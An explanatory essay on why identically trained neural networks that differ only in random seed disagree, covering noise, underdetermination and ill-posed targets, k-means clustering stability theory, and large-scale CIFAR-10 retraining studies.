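# What disagreement between identically trained models shows about whether a learned structure is real

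## What a random seed changes, and three explanations of disagreement

Training a neural network involves random choices, and a random seed is the number from which the computer generates them. Two training runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds usually produce different networks. The networks may score nearly the same on a test and still answer many of its questions differently, or differ in their internal structure.

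Engineers often treat variation between seeds as a nuisance and average it away. It matters more when someone treats a learned object as a finding, for example, when a researcher interprets a direction inside a language model as that model's representation of truth, or a company relies on a classifier to identify dangerous requests. If a second run that differs only in its seed produces a different direction or verdict, at least one of the two results depends partly on chance. The disagreement may be noise. It may also arise because several solutions satisfy the training objective equally well, or because what the network is supposed to capture has no single correct answer.

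### What a seed controls

Before training starts, the program sets the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes) to random values. It then shuffles the training examples and feeds them to the network in small batches. Many programs also randomly alter the examples, for instance by flipping photographs left to right, and apply dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step.

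Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied these sources one at a time, training 100 image classifiers for each. All of them had about the same effect. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights changed, 0.25 when only the data order changed, and 0.26 when everything changed at once. Language models behave similarly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss (the error that training minimises) had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These figures are rough because there were only five models per condition.

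The reason seems to be that training is unstable and amplifies even tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen trained one network, then trained it again after changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the two networks were 30.85% and 41.27% accurate. Both finished near 90%. But over many repetitions, this one-bit change produced roughly as much variation between finished networks as a new set of starting weights did.

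Fixing the seed therefore does not always make a run repeatable. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) comes to 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes GPU training runs that were identical in every other respect. Their weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished networks still disagreed on a significant share of predictions. Rounding can also affect a finished model's output. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues generated images with the prompt and seed fixed, once alone and once in a batch with other requests. Exact repeats of a setup matched bit for bit, but for one generator, Emu3.5,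 all 100 images changed when they were generated in a batch.

Published experiments also differ in what they mean by a seed, so the word alone doesn't tell a reader what varied. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results over three seeds for a model that handles images and text, but discloses that the seed controlled only the starting weights and dropout, not the data shuffle, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. This oversight may have had little effect, since varying one source of randomness tends to produce most of the variation between runs.

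### Four objects that people rely on

A reward model scores the outputs of another model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores, so the reward model's errors carry over to the language model. According to *Helping or Herding?* (2023), the resulting language model is highly tuned to the preferences of the particular reward model used to train it.

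A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. A linear probe learns one direction in activation space and measures how far each activation points along it. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind that informed the use of probes in Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also found that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones.

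A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, together with its direction and the inputs that activate it, is a feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains how the company's researchers use SAEs. They take transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important active features, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They then reuse those features as probes on other transcripts.

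The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents a safety classifier for filtering language model prompts and responses. It labels each one as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third label exists because safety datasets follow conflicting policies.

### Levels of comparison

Runs can differ in their overall scores, in their outputs on given inputs, and in their internal directions or features. Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the others. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, accuracy barely varied between runs, yet two networks gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images on average. That is about half the maximum of 20% for two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ.

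van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found the same gap in language models. They compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

How much a score varies across seeds depends heavily on which score is measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes to the input will not alter the model's answer. An earlier study of image classifiers found a standard deviation of 0.1% for accuracy.

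*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their internal representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Networks with similar outputs, however, may have quite different internal representations.

Some internal differences between networks are meaningless, as a small example can illustrate. A network takes one number *x* and has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies *x* by an input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products. The first unit has input weight 2 and output weight 1, and the second has input weight −1 and output weight 3. The output is 2 for *x* = 1 and 3 for *x* = −1.

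Swapping the units gives the first unit weights of −1 and 3 and the second unit weights of 2 and 1. A weight-by-weight comparison of the two versions shows four differences, but the output is the same for every *x*. Averaging the two versions weight by weight would give both units input weight 0.5 and output weight 2, and the output at *x* = −1 would fall from 3 to 0.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such harmless changes. In a layer of ten interchangeable units, reordering alone gives 3,628,800 versions of the same function. With units of this kind, doubling a unit's input weight and halving its output weight also has no effect. Any comparison of internals therefore has to remove these differences first, for example by matching each unit or feature to its closest counterpart in the other run.

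A similarity measure can ignore too many differences between models. Klabunde and colleagues relay a criticism of measures that ignore every invertible linear change to a representation: when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, these measures treat all full-rank representations as equivalent, so nearly any two networks match. Which changes are harmless also depends on what is being studied. Rotating a whole layer's activations may be harmless in a study of the distances between inputs, but not when each axis has its own meaning.

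### Noise, underdetermination and ill-posed targets

Noise means differences between runs that shrink with more data, longer training or averaging. Two people who each draw 50 marbles from the same jar might estimate the share of red ones at 46% and 54%. After 5,000 draws each, their estimates would typically differ by less than about one percentage point.

Some of the disagreement between seeds can come from measurement noise rather than training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a method that sorts training problems by difficulty, using a model's sampled answers. With 32 answers per problem, the sets of problems selected by models from different seeds had a disagreement of 0.249 (one minus the share of problems common to both sets). Measuring the same model twice gave 0.202, or 81% of that. With 128 answers, the figures fell to 0.166 and 0.123. The gap between them shrank only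 from 0.047 to 0.043, so better measurement may not remove all of the disagreement between seeds, though the 128-answer figure for different seeds comes from a single pair.

Underdetermination means that several solutions satisfy the training objective equally well but differ in what they represent or do elsewhere. For example, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has the solutions *x* = 7, *y* = 3 and *x* = 8, *y* = 2, among others. Repeating the equation doesn't rule out any of them, but adding *x* − *y* = 4 leaves only the first.

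D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning unused examples from the same source as the training data. Their counterpart to the second equation is the stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to separate models that score alike on ordinary held-out data. They distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between training and use. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted the label in the training data, so one would expect every run to learn it and share the defect. When training is underspecified, some runs fail the stress test and others pass.

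An ill-posed target has no single correct answer, and it takes two forms. In the first, people apply the concept in conflicting ways. For example, a cook calls a tomato a vegetable, but a botanist doesn't. Polling more cooks and botanists would measure this split more precisely without resolving it.

In the second form, the question requires the wrong kind of answer. For example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so any ranking from strongest to weakest gets at least one pairing wrong. A program can still be required to output a ranking. If one pairing is rarer than the others in its data, every run that minimises errors will get that pairing wrong, and all the runs will agree on the same incorrect ranking.

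The explanations predict different observations:

| Explanation | More data of the same kind | Inputs unlike the training data | Asking people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Runs move closer together | Differences may grow, but more data still shrinks them | People agree on the answer |
| Underdetermination | Runs go on differing | Runs that scored alike separate | People agree on the answer |
| Ill-posed: conflicting use | Runs may settle on the majority's usage | Answers fail wherever another usage prevails | People disagree, even with clear instructions |
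| Ill-posed: wrong form of answer | Runs may settle on one forced answer | The forced answer fails on the cases it sacrificed | People agree on single cases, but no answer of the required form fits them |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three reasons why people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe disagree. Some misread the task, for instance by judging the whole conversation when they were told to judge only the response. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous: a ban on offensive language leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. And some people hold different values. Better quality control deals with the misreadings, and clearer wording resolves much of the ambiguity. Only the conflict of values leaves the target ill-posed after everyone has understood the question. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the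 line between ambiguity and values is often blurry, because clarifying a policy means choosing whose values it follows. Asking the labellers for their reasons isn't enough to tell these causes apart, because the reasons they give may be rationalisations after the fact.

The three explanations can apply at once. A safety classifier may have too few examples of a rare kind of threat, may rely on any of several cues that work equally well on its training data, and may face posts on which its labellers will never agree. This mixture affects Qwen Team's method for finding controversial cases. The team trained pairs of classifiers, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, and marked an item as controversial when the two disagreed. The method catches contested items, but it would also catch items that lie near the boundary because of mistaken labels, which the team acknowledges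 its data contain.

Probes offer another sign of a mixture. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many seeds and found that they could use the variation to pick probes that did better on both validation data and separate test data. Measurement noise alone would not carry over between the two datasets, so some probes must really have been better than others.

### A working meaning of "real"

When comparing runs, we can call a learned structure real if it is present in the data or the model and does not depend on arbitrary choices in the method that found it. A choice is arbitrary when neither the goal nor ordinary test performance favours one option over another. The seed is the clearest example. D'Amour and colleagues also include the scheme for setting starting weights and the schedule of step sizes, which engineers often choose for convenience. In the two-unit network, "one of the units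 responds to negative inputs" describes a real structure because it stays true when the units are swapped or rescaled, while "the second unit responds to negative inputs" does not, because swapping the units makes it false.

A learned structure can be real but misnamed. The training data contained a real link between surgical ink and a diagnosis of cancer, which a new seed would not have removed, but it would be wrong to call a classifier that detects ink a cancer detector. The seed is also only one arbitrary choice, and the easiest to vary. An SAE feature that returns under every seed may still depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and changing only the seed would not reveal that.

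## K-means clustering: what stability was proved to measure

Choosing the size of an SAE's dictionary resembles an older problem in clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. Before running *k*-means, a widely used clustering algorithm, an analyst has to choose the number of groups, *K*. There are no correct labels to check the result against, so many analysts run the algorithm several times for each candidate *K* and keep the one whose groupings agree best. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) traces this practice back to a 1973 study of psychiatric patients.

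Stability is still used to choose *K*. *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) describes a search for subtypes among 146 kidney tumours, with 20 seeds for each *K* from 2 to 10. By a standard measure, the clusters were best separated at *K* = 2, but the researchers chose *K* = 5 because they wanted rare clusters that reappeared across seeds.

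Suppose the data form four clumps at the corners of a square. With *K* = 2, the algorithm can cut the square horizontally or vertically. With *K* = 5, it has to split one of the four clumps, and it could be any of them. Only *K* = 4 gives the same answer every time. Von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering stability* that choosing *K* by stability is attractive partly because nobody has to define a good cluster in advance. But the square's symmetry causes much of the disagreement in this example.

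### The objective and the measure of disagreement

K-means represents each group by a centre and assigns every data point to its nearest centre. The objective is to make the average squared distance between points and their centres as small as possible:

*Q* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minₖ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ₖ‖²

Here *n* is the number of points, *x*ᵢ is a point and *c*ₖ is a centre. The algorithm starts with *K* centres, often chosen at random. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

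Two runs may find the same groups but number them differently, which is as harmless as reordering the units of a neural network. The minimal matching distance allows for this. It tries every renumbering π of the groups and keeps the one that leaves the fewest points in different groups:

*d*(*C*, *C*′) = min over π of the share of points for which *C*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ π(*C*′(*x*ᵢ))

Instability is the expected distance between the clusterings of two samples, *S* and *S*′, each containing *n* points from the same source:

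Instab(*K*, *n*) = E[*d*(*C*(*S*), *C*(*S*′))]

An instability of zero means the runs always agree. Most of the early theory varied the data sample and left the seed out of the analysis.

### Agreement on the wrong number of clusters

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, analysed an idealised algorithm that always finds the lowest possible value of the objective. They proved that if the objective has a single best solution for the distribution behind the data, instability falls to zero as the sample grows, whether or not *K* matches the number of clusters.

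Three equally large groups of points on a line are enough to show this. Three is the right number of clusters, but the analyst sets *K* = 2, so two of the groups have to share a centre:

| Positions of the groups | Split | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | {0, 1} and {10} | 0.17 |
| 0, 1, 10 | {0} and {1, 10} | 13.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | {0, 5} and {10} | 4.17 |
| 0, 5, 10 | {0} and {5, 10} | 4.17 |

When k-means is set to find two clusters in data with three groups, at 0, 1 and 10, joining the groups at 0 and 1 is far better than joining those at 1 and 10. Every large sample leads to that split, so the runs agree perfectly even though two is the wrong number of clusters.

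With the groups at 0, 5 and 10, the two splits tie. In a given sample, the end groups will usually differ slightly in size, and joining the middle group to the smaller one gives a lower k-means error. Chance determines which end group is smaller, so two large samples lead to different splits about half the time. When they do, the middle third of the data moves to the other cluster. Instability therefore settles at about 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, however much data the analyst collects.

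This is underdetermination, but moving the middle group slightly would make the disagreement sampling noise instead. If the middle group were at 4.9, joining it to the group at 0 would be slightly better. Chance differences in group size would still reverse the choice in roughly one in five samples of 150 points, but almost never in samples of 15,000.

Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006) showed in *Stability of K-Means Clustering* that when there is one best solution, the clustering is stable even if the analyst replaces all the data. When there are several, the transition between stability and instability occurs when the analyst replaces on the order of √*n* of the *n* points. In the tied example with 15,000 points, the end groups typically differ by about 100 points, so replacing about that many can change the answer.

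Ben-David and colleagues proved that ties cause instability when a symmetry of the data produces them, and conjectured that other ties do too. Ben-David, Pál and Simon (2007), in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, then showed that stability depends only on the number of best solutions when the data can take only finitely many values, as in the three-group example.

Exact symmetry is rare in real data, so the idealised algorithm should be stable for almost any *K* once the sample is large enough. It can even be stable when there are no clusters. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unique best solution for each *K* is to cut the interval into *K* equal pieces. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that it is "an exception rather than the rule" for stability to select the right number of clusters. Independently trained probes can agree for the same reason if their objective is convex,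 meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

### What random starts add

The actual *k*-means algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that neither of its two steps can improve although a better one exists. If the three groups are at 0, 4 and 10, and *K* = 2, the best split is {0, 4} and {10}, with *Q* = 2.67. If the starting centres are at 0 and 4, the points at 10 join the centre at 4, which then moves to 7. The middle group is now 3 away from that centre and 4 away from the other, so it stays with that centre. The algorithm stops at {0} and {4, 10}, with *Q* = 6.

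Starting from either of the other two pairs of groups leads to the best split. If the seed picks the pair at random, a third of runs will get stuck, even though the data are identical and the best solution is unique. But with the groups at 0, 1 and 10, all three starts lead to {0, 1} and {10}, so runs of the actual algorithm can also agree on the wrong number of clusters.

von Luxburg calls movement between different solutions "jumping" and small shifts in the boundaries of one solution "jittering". Random starts mainly cause jumping, and new samples mainly cause jittering. Jumping usually changes the groups of many more points.

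Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, explained why jumping can reveal that *K* is too large. If the clusters are far apart and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in their clusters. When *K* equals the true number of clusters, each cluster has one centre and every run gives the same result. When *K* is larger, an extra centre may start in any cluster and split it, so different seeds give different results.

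Their proof covers a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters on a line, with unlimited data. K-means is stable with *K* = 2 but unstable with *K* = 3, where it splits one cluster in about half the runs and the other cluster in the rest. The clusters have to be well separated. In the cases they checked numerically, the means were 7 standard deviations apart for the stable result and 14.5 for the unstable one. The starting centres also have to be spread across the clusters, and picking *K* data points at random often doesn't spread them this way.

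No similar result holds when *K* is too small, because runs with the same wrong *K* can either agree or disagree. Von Luxburg ran *k*-means with *K* = 2 on three round clusters, two of which were closer to each other than to the third. When the clusters were the same size, nearly every run merged the closest pair. When one cluster held 60% of the data, different runs merged different pairs.

Based on these results, von Luxburg described the universal stability of the idealised algorithm as largely an artefact of ignoring local optima. Mourer and colleagues reply that analysts usually avoid most local optima by spreading out the starting centres, running the algorithm many times and keeping the solution with the lowest *Q*. In the example with groups at 0, 4 and 10, the chance that ten random starts all get stuck is less than 1 in 50,000. Both positions are reasonable for the procedures they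 describe, since an analyst who compares single random starts may see jumping, while one who compares the best of many starts will see little of it. Better optimisation can therefore remove the disagreement that would have exposed a bad choice of *K*.

### Comparison with unclustered data

Even when runs disagree, an analyst can't just choose the *K* with the lowest instability, because instability changes with *K* for reasons unrelated to the data. Suppose two runs each assign a large number of points at random to *K* groups of equal size. After the best renumbering, the runs agree on about 1/*K* of the points. The minimal matching distance is therefore about 0.5 for *K* = 2 and 0.9 for *K* = 10, so choosing the lowest value favours small numbers of clusters.

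Another common measure is the fraction of pairs of points that one run puts together and the other separates. If both runs assign points at random to *K* equally likely clusters, this fraction is on average 2 × (1/*K*) × (1 − 1/*K*), which is 0.5 for *K* = 2, 0.18 for *K* = 10 and 0.04 for *K* = 50. With many clusters, both runs separate most pairs, so they appear to agree. The measure therefore favours large *K*, even though the assignments are just as random.

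The usual correction is to divide the observed instability by the instability of a null comparison with the same *K*. The analyst can create the null by clustering artificial data without groups, made for example by shuffling each variable separately among the data points, or by keeping the original clusterings and shuffling their labels. Comparisons of SAE features need a similar baseline because a large dictionary contains many features that could match by accident.

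Haslbeck and Wulff (2016), in *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability*, tested a correction for the pair-counting measure. They generated 100 data sets with three round clusters and considered every *K* from 2 to 50. Two uncorrected versions of the method found three clusters in 68 and 43 cases, and chose 20 or more in all the others. After correction, both versions were right every time. With seven round clusters, the uncorrected versions were never right, while the corrected ones were right in 87 and 91 cases. With seven elongated clusters, the corrected versions found the right number in only 38 and 47 cases.

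The problem has affected published medical findings. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, applied a popular stability method to simulated data with no clusters, and it chose *K* = 10, the largest number allowed. They then re-examined seven published data sets, comparing the stability of each with that of simulated data that had the same correlations between genes but only one cluster. In two, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, they found no significant evidence of any clusters (the lowest p-values were 0.15 and 0.27), although the original publications had each reported seven subtypes. The stability of these groupings is therefore no evidence for the subtypes, though the subtypes could still be real, since a test can miss weak structure.

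### Defences and repairs

Ben-David and colleagues' result that almost every *K* becomes stable with enough data left unexplained why stability had often worked in practice. Shamir and Tishby (2007), in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, answered that instability shrinks at different rates for different *K*. An analyst can compare these rates even when all the instability values are close to zero.

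They analysed three bell-shaped clusters on a line, with means at −μ, 0 and μ and a standard deviation of 1. The cluster at −μ held two-thirds of the data. For *K* = 2, 3 and 4, instability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the constants differ greatly because the boundaries lie in different places. With *K* = 3, the boundaries run through the wide gaps between the clusters. With *K* = 2, the two smaller clusters share a centre at μ/2, so the boundary is at −μ/4, much closer to the middle cluster. With *K* = 4, a boundary cuts through the largest cluster, where a slight shift puts many points in a different cluster. For μ = 8, their large-sample bounds imply that *K* = 2 is at least 50 times as unstable as *K* = 3, and *K* = 4 at least 1,000 times. In simulations with up to about four million points, the method did not fail more often as the samples grew.

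This is a good answer to the claim that stability becomes useless in large samples, but it doesn't make stability a test of whether *K* is right. If the three groups at 0, 1 and 10 are single points, *K* = 2 and *K* = 3 both have boundaries in empty space, so jittering moves no points between clusters and both are stable. *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries* (Ben-David and von Luxburg, 2008) proves that instability is low when few points lie near the boundaries, but it also gives counterexamples to the converse. A boundary can cut through a dense region and still be stable if the centres shift parallel to it. *Stability and Model Selection in K-Means Clustering* (Shamir and Tishby, 2010) maintains that the method does not break down in large samples, but warns that its assumptions can have unexpected consequences.

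Mourer and colleagues tried to repair the method by also requiring that no cluster have a stable division of its own. To score a clustering, they divide each cluster again and subtract the average stability of those subdivisions from the stability of the whole clustering. If the groups at 0, 1 and 10 each have a small natural spread, *K* = 2 scores poorly because the cluster containing the groups at 0 and 1 divides reliably into two. With *K* = 3, any further division would cut through a dense group and be unstable.

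They also replaced resampling with random noise added to each point. On data with two elongated clusters, methods based on resampling chose *K* = 4 or 6, while adding noise correctly chose *K* = 2. On 73 artificial data sets, the most successful version of their method for *k*-means found the true number of clusters in 56, compared with 45 and 20 for two older stability methods. A conventional index based on distances found it in 53, which means much of the improvement only brought stability level with a good existing alternative. On data without clusters, their method correctly returned *K* = 1. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) reports using the criterion to choose among five clustering methods.

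The analyst still has to decide how much noise to add. A little noise leaves the groups at 0 and 1 separate, while a lot merges them but leaves the group at 10 apart. Mourer and colleagues acknowledge that the noise level partly defines what counts as a cluster, so they examine a range of levels. If nobody has specified how far apart two clusters must be, the number of clusters may not be well defined, since two and three are both defensible at different scales. Even a grouping that is stable over a wide range of scales may not be the one the analyst wants. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) notes that, in collections of short texts, an algorithm can find the same coherent groups from every random start without those groups being meaningful to a reader or useful for the task.

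## Image classifiers retrained 60,000 times: disagreement that is mostly noise

Image classification, unlike clustering, has correct labels to check results against. When one run of an image classifier scores higher than another, a researcher can therefore test whether the network is better or scored higher by chance on those test images. Jordan (2023) ran this test on a very large scale in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and found that most of the difference in scores was due to chance.

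The study used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Jordan trained the same network for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training data) and ran each version 60,000 times with different seeds. The 0-epoch networks are untrained, so their accuracy is about chance level.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
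|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%, which is over 10% fewer errors than average. For most of the benchmark's history, less than one point separated the two leading methods, so a researcher could have produced an apparent advance just by trying many seeds.

### Lucky seeds and independent errors

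Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and compared each network's accuracy on both. If some seeds produce better networks, a network that does well on one half should also do well on the other. The two accuracies were correlated after short training, but the correlation had nearly disappeared after 64 epochs. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network was no better than average. Picking the best seed would have improved the reported score without improving the network.

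A simple model explains this result. Suppose each test image *i* has its own error rate ε*ᵢ*, the share of runs that misclassify it, and a run's error on one image tells us nothing about its errors on the others. Each run is then like tossing 10,000 coins with different biases. For *n* images, the variance of the test score is:

Var = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ ε*ᵢ*(1 − ε*ᵢ*)

Images that every run gets right, or that every run gets wrong, add nothing to the variance in accuracy between runs. Suppose all runs agree on 9,000 images and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. The variance is 1,000 × 0.25 / 10,000², which gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. Any two runs would have nearly the same accuracy, but about 500 images would be right in one run and wrong in the other.

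For the networks trained for 64 epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. The assumption of independent errors also works for pairs of images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

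Someone who uses a classifier cares about its accuracy on all images of the same kind, rather than on 10,000 particular ones. Independent errors average out over a larger test set, so only the variance beyond the formula's prediction reflects real differences in quality. Jordan proved that this excess gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

variance of true accuracy ≈ *n*/(*n* − 1) × (observed variance − predicted variance)

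After 64 epochs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points, so the variance (its square) was about 20 times smaller than on the test set. After 4 epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, which implies a true standard deviation of 0.52. Some networks are really better than others after short training, and longer training removes most of the difference. The result also held for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 in true accuracy.

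### Similar accuracy, different answers

These findings concern average accuracy, and many individual answers still change from run to run. Summers and Dinneen trained 20 networks on ImageNet. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, but pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 20.7% of the test images. With 50,000 test images, two networks would give different answers on more than 10,000, yet their totals of correct answers would typically differ by fewer than 100.

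This hardly matters to someone choosing between networks for their average performance, but it can matter a lot to a person whose prediction changes from one training run to another. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes this point about medical diagnosis, where some patients' results depend on the random seed if only one model is used.

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces these flips. When Summers and Dinneen did this on CIFAR-10, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single networks to 2.9% between groups of ten and 2.0% between groups of twenty. The drop alone is weak evidence that the disagreement is noise, because the averages of enough independent runs will converge whatever made the runs differ. Better evidence is that combining just two networks raised accuracy by 1.82 percentage points, so many of the flips were mistakes that another run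 could correct.

### Why disagreement often matches the error rate

In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, two networks disagreed on about as many images as each got wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this is common. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 10,000 training images, networks that differed only in their starting weights misclassified an average of 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so researchers can use this pattern to estimate a classifier's error rate on unlabelled data.

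The explanation relies on calibration. A set of runs is calibrated if, among the images that 80% of runs classify as cats, 80% are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and category. For a yes-or-no question, this means that among the inputs that a share *p* of runs labels "yes", "yes" is correct for a share *p*.

- Two randomly chosen runs disagree if the first says "yes" and the second "no", which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The disagreement rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*).
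- When the correct answer is "yes", a share 1 − *p* of runs is wrong. When it is "no", a share *p* is wrong. The error rate is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*, which is also 2*p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.8, both rates are 0.32. They match for every *p* and therefore over the whole test set, but not for single inputs. If 80% of runs label an input "yes", the disagreement rate is 0.32, but the error rate is 0.2 if "yes" is correct and 0.8 if it isn't.

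The same reasoning shows how much test scores should vary. Each of these inputs contributes *p*(1 − *p*), half the error rate of its group, to the sum in the variance formula. If true accuracy barely varies, the variance of the test score is therefore about the error rate divided by 2*n*. With 5% error and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. Jordan checked this on 511 yes-or-no tasks made by dividing the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, and the predictions fitted almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). With a calibrated method, a researcher can estimate without training more networks how much of a difference in scores could be luck.

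Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration this argument needs gets worse as disagreement grows. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same categories. On both test sets, calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They also call the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this as a limitation.

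Kirsch and Gal also found that the error rate kept rising almost in a straight line with disagreement, even as calibration got worse. Disagreement can therefore still serve as a rough warning of errors on new data, but it doesn't give the error rate, which can be much higher when runs make the same mistakes. If every run outputs "yes" for a set of inputs and the correct answer is "no" for 5% of them, disagreement is zero but the error rate is 5%. In Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet experiment, the networks were wrong on 28.1% of images but disagreed on only 20.7%.

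### Which source of randomness matters most

Studies disagree about which source of randomness matters most. According to Jordan's review, Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that the starting weights affected predictions more than the data order, at least when the training steps were smaller than ideal. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement but fixing the data order didn't. Bouthillier and colleagues reported in 2021 that data order mattered more. Summers and Dinneen's single-bit experiment suggests that the source hardly matters, because training amplifies even the smallest change.

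The length of training may explain some of this conflict. Jordan found that after one epoch, varying only one source of randomness produced 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three (starting weights, data order and image alterations). After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all three did.

Jordan also repeated the single-bit experiment with a slightly larger change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After short training, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for networks with entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%. With long enough training, any one source of randomness produces nearly all the variation, so it makes little sense to ask which contributes most.

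Instability also depends on the type of model. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear classifier, which has a convex objective and no hidden layers, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.28 points.

A single small change has the most effect early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, altered one weight in one copy, and trained both on exactly the same sequence of data. Altering the weight early in training reliably led to a different solution, but the same change later did not. But Summers and Dinneen found nearly as much variation in accuracy when the seeds differed only after the first 50 of 500 epochs as when they differed from the start. These results are compatible, because a network that can recover from one small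 change may not recover from different random choices at every later step.

### Fine-tuning language models

Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varies between tasks and more pre-training sometimes reduces it. As this would suggest, fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further for a particular task, often differ less from one another than runs from scratch. But fine-tuning can also fail badly under some seeds.

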